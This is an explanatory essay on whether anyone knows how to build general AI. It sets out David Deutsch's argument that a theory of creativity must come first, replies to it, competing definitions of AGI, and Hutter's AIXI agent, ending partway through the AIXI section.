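# Does anyone know how to build general AI? Proposals, partial progress and the role of creativity

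## The dispute and what would count as an idea for general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, would be a machine with the breadth of human cognitive ability. A chess program can only play chess, but a general AI could also learn a trade, follow a legal argument, plan a journey, and make progress on a problem nobody had prepared it for. Researchers had this aim early on. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted machines that could handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Roitblat (2025) quotes that prediction in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* and recounts how most of the field had turned to specific problems by the end of the 1960s.

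People disagree sharply about whether anyone knows how to build general AI. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI", as TIME reported. Critics think nobody has ever known. The physicist David Deutsch wrote in 2012 that the field "has made no progress whatever" in six decades, a claim that the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes and disputes. Erik Larson's 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that success on narrow applications gets us "not one step closer to general intelligence", in a passage that Conversational Leadership's *Why computers can't think the way we do* reproduces. Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* excerpts a New York Times article of May 2025 in which many scientists said that general AI would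 take a new idea beyond present neural networks. All of these statements predate the systems of 2026, and people now argue over whether those systems answer them.

### Four claims

The critics' position runs together four claims that can be true or false separately:

1. No concrete proposal for general AI exists. A concrete proposal is a plan detailed enough for someone else to try to build it and see it fail.
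2. AI researchers work only on subproblems, that is, on single abilities such as vision, speech recognition or game playing.
3. Combining components does not add up to generality. A component is a working part of a larger system, such as a language model, a memory store or a planner.
4. Nobody can build general AI before someone has a theory of creativity.

Few critics make all four claims. Davies (2025), in *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, makes the one about the lack of a proposal, writing that "no one has presented a theory of how to get to intelligent computers". A review of Larson's book in Mind Matters (2021) attributes to Larson the views that good ideas for general AI are "wholly lacking" and that research gets results only on narrow problems. The claims about combination and creativity come mainly from Deutsch (2019), who argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that general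 intelligence is the ability to create new explanations, and that no number of added functions will produce it.

A sceptic in 1890 could have made the same complaints about flying machines. "Nobody has a concrete proposal" would have been false, because William Henson had patented a steam-powered monoplane in 1842, with drawings of its wings, engine and propellers. It never flew, but the proposal was concrete enough to be proved wrong. "Inventors work only on subproblems" would have been about half true, because Otto Lilienthal was studying wings and gliding but Clément Ader had built a whole steam-driven aircraft. "Wings plus an engine do not make an aeroplane" would have been true of the combinations people had tried, which lacked good steering, but not of the one the Wright brothers flew in 1903. "Flight must wait for a theory of lift" would have been false, because the Wrights worked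 from their own wind-tunnel measurements, and a mathematical theory good enough for designing wings came later.

None of this shows which complaints about AI are right. The Wrights could measure lift, so they could tell a better wing from a worse one long before they had an aeroplane. Roitblat argues that nobody has a quantitative way to estimate how close a system is to general intelligence, and The Decoder's *true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports Deutsch's view that no one can test for it the way they test software. If they are right, the lesson from aviation applies poorly to AI.

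If someone built a general AI by joining components, without a theory of creativity, the claims about combination and creativity would both be false. If instead a single network acquired the whole range of abilities in training, the creativity claim would be false, but it might still be true that joining components never produces general AI. A fully detailed proposal can also exist even if everyone who follows it is bound to fail because they lack a theory of creativity.

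### What "having an idea" can mean

An idea for general AI may be only a specification, which states what the machine would do but gives no practical way to build it. For aviation, "carries a person through the air under control and lands intact" is a specification, and someone with no knowledge of how to build an aircraft could have written it. An architecture lists the parts and how they connect, such as fixed wings for lift, an engine and propeller for thrust, and movable surfaces for steering.

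A training recipe is the data, objective and learning procedure from which the designers expect abilities to develop. The nearest counterpart in aviation, though not an exact one, would be a routine for testing hundreds of wing shapes in a wind tunnel, keeping those that lift best and varying them again, so that nobody needs to know beforehand what the final wing will look like. The last item is a working demonstration, which in aviation is a flight.

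Someone can have an idea in one of these senses without having one in the others. An exact specification may be useless to an engineer. An architecture is not yet a concrete proposal if it contains a box marked "reasoning" that nobody knows how to fill. A recipe may work even though its inventors cannot explain why, in which case they have a demonstration but no theory.

Much of the argument about whether anyone "knows how" switches between these senses. Davies asks for engineering principles and for an explanation of what learning, thinking and innovation are, which is more than a recipe. A recipe alone could justify Altman's confidence that OpenAI knows how to build AGI. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a September 2026 model, credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work, but doesn't give enough detail for anyone outside the company to repeat the recipe.

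Secrecy also makes the dispute harder to settle. Davies criticises an interview with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now has his own company. When the interviewer asked how one might build machines that learn as people do, Sutskever claimed to have many opinions but declined to give them, because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". Davies treats this as a failure to answer, which it is, but Sutskever may still have had an idea. Outsiders can only check whether a concrete proposal has been made public, so the critics' first claim is best read as a claim about public proposals.

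### How present systems work

Nearly all the systems in dispute are neural networks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such a network as layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections of varying strength. Engineers call these strengths weights. Each layer passes its results to the next. In a network for images, the early layers come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. Training produces these detectors without anyone writing them by hand. An algorithm compares the network's output with the desired one, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, makes those changes, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

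A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The usual measure of its error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the word or fragment that actually came next. This error is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Bengio and colleagues say it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has broad information about the world but is not specialised for any particular task.

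Developers then refine the base model. One method is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which rewarded actions become more likely. The reward may come from people who rate the model's answers or, for mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is correct. Developers have also used reinforcement learning to train models to write out intermediate steps before answering, and Bengio and colleagues credit these "chains of thought" with large gains on hard problems.

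A model needs other software around it to become a product. GPT-5, for example, was a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other models to work with. A good scaffold lets a model pursue a long task through many steps.

These details bear on the claim that researchers work only on subproblems, because it is not obvious whether predicting the next word is a subproblem. It looks like one because it is a single task with a single score. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article of September 2026, reports the contrary view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. He argues that to predict text well, a model must learn grammar and a good deal about the world the text describes, and that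 people can then ask it an open-ended range of things. On this view, pretraining is an integrated approach, a method meant to produce the whole range of abilities in one system, even though its objective looks narrow. A scaffolded model is also a combination of components, so the same product can be evidence about both integrated training and combination, and it takes some care to tell which of the two produced its abilities.

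Roitblat doubts that the machine contributes much to a language model's success. His paper lists seventeen things that people contribute, including the training data, the number and types of layers, the training task, the choice of problems and the prompt. It lists one contribution from the machine, the adjustment of parameters. The list is a useful corrective to talk of models that teach themselves, but the count is misleading because adjusting parameters covers everything the network learns in training, from edge detectors to grammar.

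### What "general" means

Many arguments about AGI confuse how general a system is with how good it is. Musser illustrates the difference with the pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models were barely articulate, but they were general, because a user could make almost any request and get some sort of attempt. Agüera y Arcas therefore holds that general AI arrived with those early models. Joscha Bach, another researcher in Musser's article, disagrees. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than a human being, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better.

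Breadth comes in degrees. "Levels of AGI", a framework that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, grades performance finely but sorts systems only into narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a reply by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who propose five levels of generality based on how wide a range of tasks an agent has mastered. Human generality also has limits. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) raises this as an objection, noting that the AI researcher François Chollet calls human cognition "general" only in a limited sense. The objection applies to definitions that require unlimited generality, but not to those that require only human breadth.

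*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts definitions of general AI into five families by what each one counts, plus a sceptical position that counts nothing. One family draws on the testing of human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for example, requires a machine to match a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Another family follows Chollet. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument that benchmarks measure skill, which enough training data can produce, whereas intelligence is how efficiently a system learns what it was not prepared for.

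Aguilera Briones then tested one claim against each family, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks.

| What the definition counts | Example | Result for the systems of 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on cognitive tasks | The popular view that beating most people at writing, coding and analysis is enough | AGI |
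| Replacement of human workers | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Position on a scale of performance and breadth | "Levels of AGI" | Only "Emerging AGI", the first rung |
| Match with a human ability profile | *A Definition of AGI* | Not AGI, with long-term memory a marked weakness |
| Efficiency at learning new tasks | Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles | Not AGI |
| Nothing, since any threshold reflects values | Sceptics about the term | No verdict |

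These results are now out of date. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in Chollet's series, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Better scores have not solved the underlying problem, which is that people can agree on every score and still disagree about whether the system is general.

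OpenAI's descriptions of AGI leave much undefined. Its charter refers to autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and elsewhere the company has written of systems "generally smarter than humans". In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asks why economic value should set the threshold, and which humans the systems must be smarter than, at what, and with what tools. In the same article, Altman calls AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described having reached AGI as a personal belief that users could accept or not, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

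Much of the dispute depends on how general AI is defined. Someone who requires only breadth can cite an existing system as evidence that nobody needed a theory of creativity to build general AI, while someone who requires the ability to create new explanations can deny that the same system refutes the claim about creativity. Human breadth is the more useful starting standard because it does not settle the question of creativity by definition.

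### What different kinds of evidence can show

A philosophical argument can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that actual machines fit those premises. For example, it can show that if creativity means revising one's goals, a machine with fixed goals could never be creative. Similarly, a mathematical theorem can prove facts about an ideal learner, but not how closely a real computer resembles that learner.

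A single sufficiently detailed published plan would refute the claim that no concrete proposal for general AI exists, though it might not work. Research on vision, speech and games fed into later, broader systems, which is evidence against treating work on subproblems as a dead end. That history does not establish that the remaining steps will go the same way.

Controlled experiments are the best evidence on whether models can combine skills. An experimenter can train a model on two skills separately, withhold every example that needs both, and then test it on a task that requires both. Such experiments are often limited to small models and artificial tasks, because outsiders seldom know what was in a commercial model's training data.

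Systems in use show what large models can do on problems people care about, but they are poor evidence of how the models do it. Roitblat illustrates the difficulty with a chequerboard that has had two opposite corner squares of the same colour removed. The problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A program might try every arrangement and report that none works. Or it might use the fact that each domino covers one square of each colour, while the board now has 32 of one and 30 of the other. Both methods give the answer "no", but only the second applies immediately to a bigger board.

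Credit is also hard to assign. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis among that November's results, but adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. AGI Society similarly points out that when a company has several models, one model's achievement does not show that another has the same ability.

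Surveys can show whether AI researchers agree and whether they generally think a new idea is necessary, but not whether they are right. When a questionnaire leaves "AGI" undefined, two people who give the same date may also be forecasting different machines.

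## The argument that creativity must be explained first

David Deutsch, one of the founders of the theory of quantum computation, argued in a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon (abridged version at Oxford Martin School, 2012) that general AI must wait for a theory of creativity. He returned to the argument in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). Unlike some critics of AI, he has no doubt that a general AI can exist. He told the podcaster Naval in *The Deutsch Files III* (2024) that he could write one on the computer he already owns, "if I knew how". He thinks the missing piece is a philosophical explanation of how people come up with new ideas, which nobody has yet.

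He starts from the philosophy of Karl Popper, who thought that people learn by guessing at a solution to a problem and then looking for errors in the guess. Scientists are commonly thought to collect observations and generalise from them, which philosophers call induction, but Popper thought that nobody had ever learned anything that way. In his view, observations matter because they can show that a guess is wrong. A theory that survives is the best guess so far, but it is not certain or even probable. Popper meant this to cover all learning. A child, for example, cannot copy the meaning of a word from a parent's mind, so she has to guess it, and guess again when that fails.

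Deutsch calls this process conjecture and criticism, and he thinks its most important products are explanations of why something is so. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes his example of the calendar. He had seen the year begin with "19" thousands of times, without exception. Someone who only extrapolated from past dates would have expected "19" again, but Deutsch was not surprised when the year began with "20", because he knew how people number years.

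### The steps of the argument

Put in order, the two essays give this argument:

1. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical process, and what a brain does is a physical process. So some program would be a general AI.
2. General intelligence is the ability to create new explanations, and every thinker, human or machine, does this by conjecture and criticism.
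3. Nobody can derive explanations from data. Data can only help to criticise guesses that somebody has already made.
4. No fixed test of outputs defines this ability, because nobody can say in advance what a new explanation will look like, and because a thinker changes its own aims as it goes.
5. Training a program towards a testable objective requires such a test. Adding a predetermined function requires someone to know beforehand what the function should do.
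6. So neither method can produce a general AI, and someone must first explain how creativity works.

Deutsch uses chess to argue that making a program better at a fixed goal takes it further from generality. Every chess position has a finite tree of possible continuations, far too big to search in full, and a chess engine has to find a branch that leads to checkmate or at least a draw. According to Deutsch, every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more narrowly to branches likely to reach that goal. A general AI could also learn to win, but it could refuse to play, aim for the most interesting position instead of the winning one, or invent a different game. A chess engine cannot consider these alternatives, and Deutsch says that this inability is what enables it to play.

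Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them. They rule out training to a test and adding functions one at a time, but they don't rule out producing creativity as a by-product of a process aimed at something else, or copying a creative system without understanding it.

### Whether such a program exists

The premise about emulation is the best supported. Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine, given the right instructions, can carry out any computation that any machine of its kind can. Deutsch extended the idea from computation to physics in the 1980s. He told Naval the result was that, if quantum theory is true, Turing's conjecture holds for physical objects.

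Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) objects that this universality may have limits. No description of atoms will pick out all possible vehicles, since almost anything can serve as one, and the same goes for games. That is true, but it only slightly weakens the case for universality, because an emulated brain would recognise vehicles for the same reasons as the original, and nobody would have to define "vehicle" to run it.

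But this answer poses a problem for Deutsch's conclusion. If a computer can emulate a brain in fine enough detail, then someone with a good enough scan and knowledge of the physics could run a general AI without knowing how creativity works. This isn't a practical plan, because nobody can make such a scan of a human brain and the emulation might need an absurd amount of computation. But if Deutsch holds that computation is universal, he can claim only that building a general AI without a theory of creativity is infeasible, not that it is impossible in principle.

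Deutsch also infers from universality that a human brain can think anything a general AI can, given enough time and memory. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel challenged him with the results of a national literacy survey. Between 21 and 24 percent of Americans fell into the lowest level, which meant they could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether they could explain quantum computing. When Naval asked about learning early in life, Deutsch attributed rare skills largely to interest. He said he would love to speak other languages like a native but isn't interested enough to do the work. Interest surely explains some differences between people, but because it can be used to explain any failure, the explanation is hard to test, which should concern a follower of Popper.

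Deutsch treats creativity as all or nothing. If it comes in degrees, a machine can have a little of it and researchers can make progress by adding more. His claim that the field had made no progress by 2012 makes sense only if creativity does not come in degrees.

### Where new guesses come from

In his 2019 essay Deutsch rejects Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical treatment of learning from evidence, as an account of thinking. The rule is

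P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

where P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis before the data arrive, P(d | h) is how likely the data would be if the hypothesis were true, P(d) is how likely the data are overall, and P(h | d) is the new probability of the hypothesis. A hypothesis with P(h) = 0 stays at zero whatever the data, and one that nobody has put on the list has no probability to update. So the rule can choose among guesses but can't make one. As a point about the rule, this is correct.

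Readers in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* responded by adding to the list. One proposed a program that generates hypotheses at random, works out what they imply and compares the results with the data, which the reader said would be slow but would work. Another compared this to turning up at a conference with a Go program that considers every possible sequence of moves. When the first reader wrote that creativity is "just search", someone answered that dark matter is "just physics". By the end they more or less agreed that the hard part is finding good guesses in a reasonable time, but they still disagreed about whether that is a job for philosophers or engineers.

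Popper's theory of conjecture and criticism is only a specification, and it also leaves open how a machine would come up with its conjectures. Conscious Entities points out that a Popperian still has to say which hypotheses to try, out of a very large and perhaps infinite number. Deutsch acknowledges the gap in the version from the Oxford Martin School. He writes that without Popper's theory of knowledge nobody can begin to guess what a general AI must do, but that clearing away the misconceptions "will not, by itself, provide the answer".

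Deutsch's argument may not exclude present methods. He rejects the idea that theories can be extracted from data, and training a neural network is not quite that. Popper described learning as trial and "the elimination of error", which partly fits training, since training repeatedly adjusts weights to reduce an error. But the training algorithm calculates each change from the data, whereas Popper's guesses come first, and it changes billions of numbers rather than explanations. A trained language model can, however, write down a guess, write objections to it and try again. Nothing in Popper's account rules out those objections catching real mistakes, and experiments can test whether they do.

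Deutsch also denies that creativity is only recombination. If every idea were just a rearrangement of older ones, he told Naval, a skyscraper would contain nothing that wasn't already there when our ancestors were banging rocks together. Likewise, the ability to fly was not in the DNA of the pterodactyl's ancestors until it evolved. But he also said that the only false word in "creativity is just mixing things together" is "just". Evolution produces new abilities by varying what exists and keeping what works. So showing that a machine recombines what it has read does not show that it cannot create.

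### Whether a test can exist

Much of Deutsch's argument rests on the claim that no fixed test can define creative thinking. His example in the 2012 essay is a program to explain dark matter, the unseen mass that astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies. To specify the program by its outputs, you would need a list of acceptable explanations. But then you would already have the explanations, so the program would not have created them.

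The example confuses listing the right answers with checking an answer. A programmer can write a proof checker without knowing any interesting proofs. It will accept any valid proof, including one that uses a method she never imagined, and checkers of this kind accepted several of the AI proofs of 2026. So in mathematics, a fixed test can reward something new. A reader of *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* argued similarly that a computer can compare a proposed explanation of dark matter with existing data, without a human judge.

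An explanation of dark matter is harder to score than a proof. The sentence "Something makes galaxies rotate at exactly the speeds we observe" fits the rotation data perfectly but explains nothing. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch says that good explanations are hard to vary, meaning that changing a detail stops them from accounting for what they are meant to explain. Physicists can often judge whether an explanation meets this standard, but nobody has written a scoring program that they would trust to do it for them. Deutsch's claim therefore has real force for explanations, although it is false for proofs.

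Deutsch argues that early humans who made clothes and campfires must have been creative, yet hardly anything improved for hundreds of thousands of years because their cultures punished new ideas. An observer who counted their inventions per century would have concluded that they had no creativity. If Deutsch is right, outputs are a poor guide to the underlying ability. But by the same reasoning, nobody can conclude that a language model lacks creativity because it has not yet produced a great theory.

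Deutsch also moves too quickly from the objective used in training to the aims of the trained system. He says a general AI must choose its own objectives, and that programmers will therefore have to give up training towards a testable one. But a system's own objectives can differ from the one used to train it. Natural selection favoured our ancestors only for leaving surviving descendants, yet some of those descendants have taken vows of celibacy or spent their lives on chess. A language model that learned to predict text can discuss why chess bores people, or make up a variant with different rules, although it does so because somebody asked rather than because it decided to. Deutsch's chess example is decisive about chess engines, but against language models it mostly raises the question of who chooses the problem.

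### What evolution did without a theory

Creativity first appeared without anyone having a theory of it. Deutsch himself calls the evolution of our ancestors the only known case of thought beginning in the universe.

In 2012 Deutsch argued that programmers could not create general AI with evolutionary algorithms, which vary a population of programs and keep the ones that score best. The scoring would require judges who already had the ability they were looking for. A reader of *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* replied that natural evolution had already produced intelligence without any judge of intelligence. The same reader argued that a weak test may be enough, and gave the example of a program that tries to predict whether other programs will ever stop running. No such predictor can be perfect, but if it predicts that a program will never stop, and the program is still running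 after a great many steps, that is some evidence in the predictor's favour, and it is easy to get. Another reader warned that genetic algorithms and natural evolution differ for subtle technical reasons, so success in one doesn't guarantee success in the other.

Deutsch returned to the idea in 2019 and asked whether we could make general AIs evolve from a population of ape-like AIs in a virtual world. His objection is mainly moral. He writes that if the experiment succeeded, it would be the most immoral in history, because nobody knows how to get that result without creating vast suffering. Nobody knows how to stop the new minds from settling into a static culture either. These are serious reasons not to try the experiment, but he doesn't say it couldn't work. If it did, there would be a general AI that nobody had designed from a theory of creativity.

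His explanation of why creativity evolved makes this position harder to defend. He thinks selection favoured people who could take in the culture they were born into. An ape can copy simple movements, but nobody can copy a complicated new behaviour without guessing what each part of it is for. In his view, creativity arose as a way of copying faithfully, and people used it for invention only much later. A language model also learns by copying, since it is trained to reproduce what people have written. If copying human culture well enough requires guessing the reasons behind it, then training a machine to copy might produce one that guesses them too.

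Gustav Söderström of Spotify made a related point in Sana's *The beginning of infinity*, a podcast interview with Deutsch. He argued that because the models' output looks much like ours, either they do what we do or engineers have found another way to produce it, and he thought the first possibility was simpler. Deutsch answered that a language model "doesn't at all do what we do". He may be right. A person who grasps the explanation needs only a few examples, while a model is trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and that quantity may let it do without explanations. But his premises don't establish that he is right, and settling the question requires examining how the models learn.

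Another difference between evolution and thought, Deutsch told Naval, is that evolution has to move in small steps, each of which must leave a living organism. An engineer can suggest a new kind of tailplane in one sentence, while a series of tiny changes towards it would probably produce aeroplanes that don't fly. For the same reason, evolution will never build a defence against asteroids. This seems right, but evolution's small steps also produced minds that can make large ones. So even if training changes a network only a little at a time, the finished network need not be limited to making small changes itself.

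Evolution took billions of years and used a whole planet, so its success does not tell us whether people have the resources to repeat it. Deutsch's argument in the Oxford Martin School text suggests that less may be needed. Humans can create explanations and apes cannot, he says, so the information for doing it must lie in the relatively tiny number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He infers that a single idea may separate us from general AI, though it would be "one of the best ideas ever". A reader on LessWrong pointed out that if intelligence needs A, B, C and D, and chimpanzees have the first three, then D may be tiny and still be useless to anyone who hasn't already built the equivalent of a chimpanzee. The argument also fits poorly with Deutsch's view that a theory must come first, because if blind mutation found the missing piece, engineers trying out variations on an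 already capable system might find it too.

### Engineering before theory

Like the Wright brothers, the builders of early steam engines got ahead of theory. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and James Watt patented his separate condenser in 1769. Sadi Carnot published the first general analysis of heat engines in 1824, and the laws of thermodynamics took shape around 1850. The engine builders knew about air pressure, and Watt carefully measured how much steam his model engine wasted, but they had no general theory. Conscious Entities suggested in 2015 that AI might develop the same way, with the practicalities first and the "high theory" afterwards.

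Deutsch says that treating a general AI as a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas is like trying to cure infectious diseases by balancing the bodily humours. This is a fair warning about false theories, but Edward Jenner needed neither the humours nor the right theory of infection to vaccinate a boy against smallpox in 1796. He had noticed that people who caught cowpox seemed not to catch smallpox, and he tested the idea decades before anyone had established that germs cause disease.

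Deutsch could give a good answer, the same one that weakens the comparison with the Wrights. Watt could measure how much coal his engines burned and Jenner could see who fell ill, but creativity may have no such measure. Checkable proofs and successful predictions are only partial tests of it. It is unclear whether partial tests are enough to guide research, though natural selection had no better ones.

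AI itself provides another example. Conscious Entities argued that recognition, which it took to be the basis of nearly all thought, could never be an algorithm. To apply a rule, you must first recognise the things it applies to. If that recognition also worked by rules, you would need to recognise the things *those* rules applied to, and so on. A reader replied that the regress could end in something primitive and hardwired. Image-recognition networks, which start from only the brightness of pixels, have since shown that it can. Recognising a face is much less than explaining dark matter, but engineers produced an ability that a thoughtful writer believed no algorithm could have, and they did so without first explaining it.

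*If you can't program it, you haven't understood it* (2024) takes its title from a sentence it quotes from *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch's test for anyone who claims to have explained consciousness or another mental ability. The test is that if you understand an ability, you can program it. His argument about general AI depends on the reverse, that if you can produce an ability in a program, you must have understood it. The reverse is false for systems that learn. Even an ordinary algorithm can be programmed by someone who doesn't fully understand it. Deutsch said in the Sana interview that he can follow Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, line by line and prove that it works, but has no intuition of why.

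We may be able to recognise a creative machine without a theory of creativity. Deutsch shares Turing's supposition that we will know a general AI when we see one, but denies that this helps anyone to build it. He also told Naval that nobody can prove anything about general AI without a theory of it, because you can't prove something about a thing you can't define. If so, nobody can prove that a language model will never become a general AI. The dispute is over whether building one requires a theory first, and on this Deutsch sounds less strict in conversation than in print. With unlimited time, he said, he would turn some of his "wild ideas" into programs and "see what happens".

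### Goertzel's practical obstacles

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, answered the Aeon essay in October 2012 with *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet*. He agreed that general AI was possible but thought progress had been slow for more ordinary reasons: computers were too weak, little money went into research on general intelligence, and components were hard to integrate. He argued that the parts of the brain had evolved to work closely together, while AI researchers had developed their algorithms separately and had not yet found the right way to join them. Researchers such as Jürgen Schmidhuber had also already published formal theories of creativity.

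If Goertzel's explanation is right, faster chips, more money and better integration should bring general AI closer without a breakthrough in philosophy, whereas Deutsch's explanation implies that they should bring only better tools. Since 2012 computing power and spending have grown enormously and AI systems have become far more capable, which fits Goertzel's explanation. The progress supports his third obstacle, integration, less well, because much of the gain came from training large single networks rather than from closely integrated designs like the one he now pursues in OpenCog Hyperon.

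Deutsch can accept all of this progress without changing his position. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Siskin lists "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI" among the main points of one of his talks. Anyone who makes this claim should explain what would count as progress in AGI.

### Language models and the quantum gravity test

Deutsch has since told Sana that language models let him write perhaps twice as fast and are going in "a great direction", but that it is almost the opposite of the direction of general AI. When his hosts asked what a sign of general AI would be, he said it would be a book or paper, rather than anything in a machine, in which somebody says what general intelligence is and explains why a program with that property would be generally intelligent. He wants to see this theory more than the AI, which would be "just a person".

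Deutsch gave the other answer on 24 September 2025, when Sam Altman was in Berlin to collect an award at the publisher Axel Springer. Telecom Live's *Would that be enough to convince you* recounts how Axel Springer's Mathias Döpfner asked Altman for his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by bringing in Deutsch live from Oxford. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it* quotes at length the case Altman put to Deutsch. Altman asked him to suppose that in a few years GPT-8 worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum physics, and could tell the story of how it did so and "why it decided to work on that". Its answers would still look like ordinary language model output. Altman asked whether that would be general intelligence, and Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's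 *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

Deutsch's concession is bigger than it may have sounded. In Altman's story, nobody has published a theory of creativity. If OpenAI trained GPT-8 much as it trained the earlier models, and GPT-8 passed the test, people would have built a general AI without first explaining creativity, on evidence that Deutsch has agreed to accept. He deserves credit for saying so, because Popper wanted people who hold a theory to say what would count against it. Deutsch could still expect a theory to come before any such machine, which would make the two answers consistent, but that would be a prediction that his argument hasn't proved.

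According to The Decoder, he later explained that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, not turning prompts into output. So the part of Altman's question about *why* the model chose the problem matters most. If an employee types in "solve quantum gravity", the model has not chosen anything, however brilliant the solution. By this standard, a proof of a famous conjecture wouldn't count for much if people had picked the conjecture for the machine. The standard looks harsh when applied to people, since many doctoral students work on problems their supervisors gave them and nobody concludes that they can't think.

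A story is also easy for a language model to fake. A model trained on physicists' memoirs could produce a moving account of a curiosity it never had. People misreport their motives too, but investigators could check a machine's account against the records to see whether anyone had set the problem, what the model tried and gave up, and whether its stated reason for choosing the problem affected what it did next.

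Windows Central raises a different objection, that a model could solve quantum gravity without being good at a wide range of other things. This is right if general AI means having abilities as broad as a human's, since such a model might be very bad at planning a journey. Deutsch would be less worried, because he thinks anything that can create one real explanation can in principle create any other. Patel's question about adults who cannot read a driving licence again counts against this all-or-nothing view of creativity.

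It might also take a long time to find out whether GPT-8 had succeeded. Physicists expect most effects of quantum gravity to be far too small for current experiments to detect, so a new theory could agree with every known measurement and still be wrong. Physicists would have to look for mistakes in GPT-8's explanation, as they do with one another's.

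## Mathematical accounts of general intelligence and creativity

Deutsch told Naval that nobody can prove anything about general AI without first defining it. Hutter had given one exact definition more than twenty years earlier. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) described an agent that would learn to act well in any environment a computer could simulate. Hutter called it AIXI, after AI and the Greek letter ξ (xi), and argued that it was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible".

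Hutter's agent, AIXI, combines two older theories. In decision theory, an agent that already knows how the world responds should take the action with the highest expected reward. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff worked out how an ideal reasoner could predict a sequence without knowing what was producing it. AIXI predicts as Solomonoff proposed, then uses decision theory to choose its actions.

### How AIXI chooses an action

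At each step, the agent acts and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. The agent doesn't know what is producing these responses, so it considers every computer program that could be producing them. It discards the programs whose output disagrees with what it has seen and gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so simpler hypotheses count for more.

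Suppose only two programs fit the history. One is 3 bits long and predicts that the next observation will be 1, and the other is 5 bits long and predicts 0. Their weights are 2⁻³ = 1/8 and 2⁻⁵ = 1/32. The probability of a 1 is therefore (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/32) = 0.8.

The agent now bets on the next observation. A correct bet on 1 earns 1 point and a correct bet on 0 earns 5. Betting on 1 has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, while betting on 0 has an expected reward of 0.2 × 5 = 1. The agent therefore bets on 0, although it assigns 1 four times the probability. If a 1 appears, the 5-bit program no longer fits the history, and the agent permanently discards it.

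The full rule does the same for every program and for many steps ahead:

aₜ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₘ) × W

W = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t, m | The present step and the last step the agent plans for |
| aₜ | The action at step t |
| eₜ | What the environment sends back at step t: an observation and the reward rₜ |
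| U | A universal computer, in effect a fixed programming language |
| q, ℓ(q) | A program that might be the environment, and its length in bits |
| W | The total weight of the programs that would produce e₁…eₘ in response to a₁…aₘ |
| arg max | The present action that makes everything to its right as large as possible |
| max, Σ | The best choice of a later action, and the sum over everything the environment might send back |

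The maxima and sums alternate because the agent sees each response before choosing again. An action can therefore be worth taking for what the agent learns from it. An agent with twenty steps left might use one to try a lever that probably gives no reward, since finding a good lever would increase its reward on the other nineteen.

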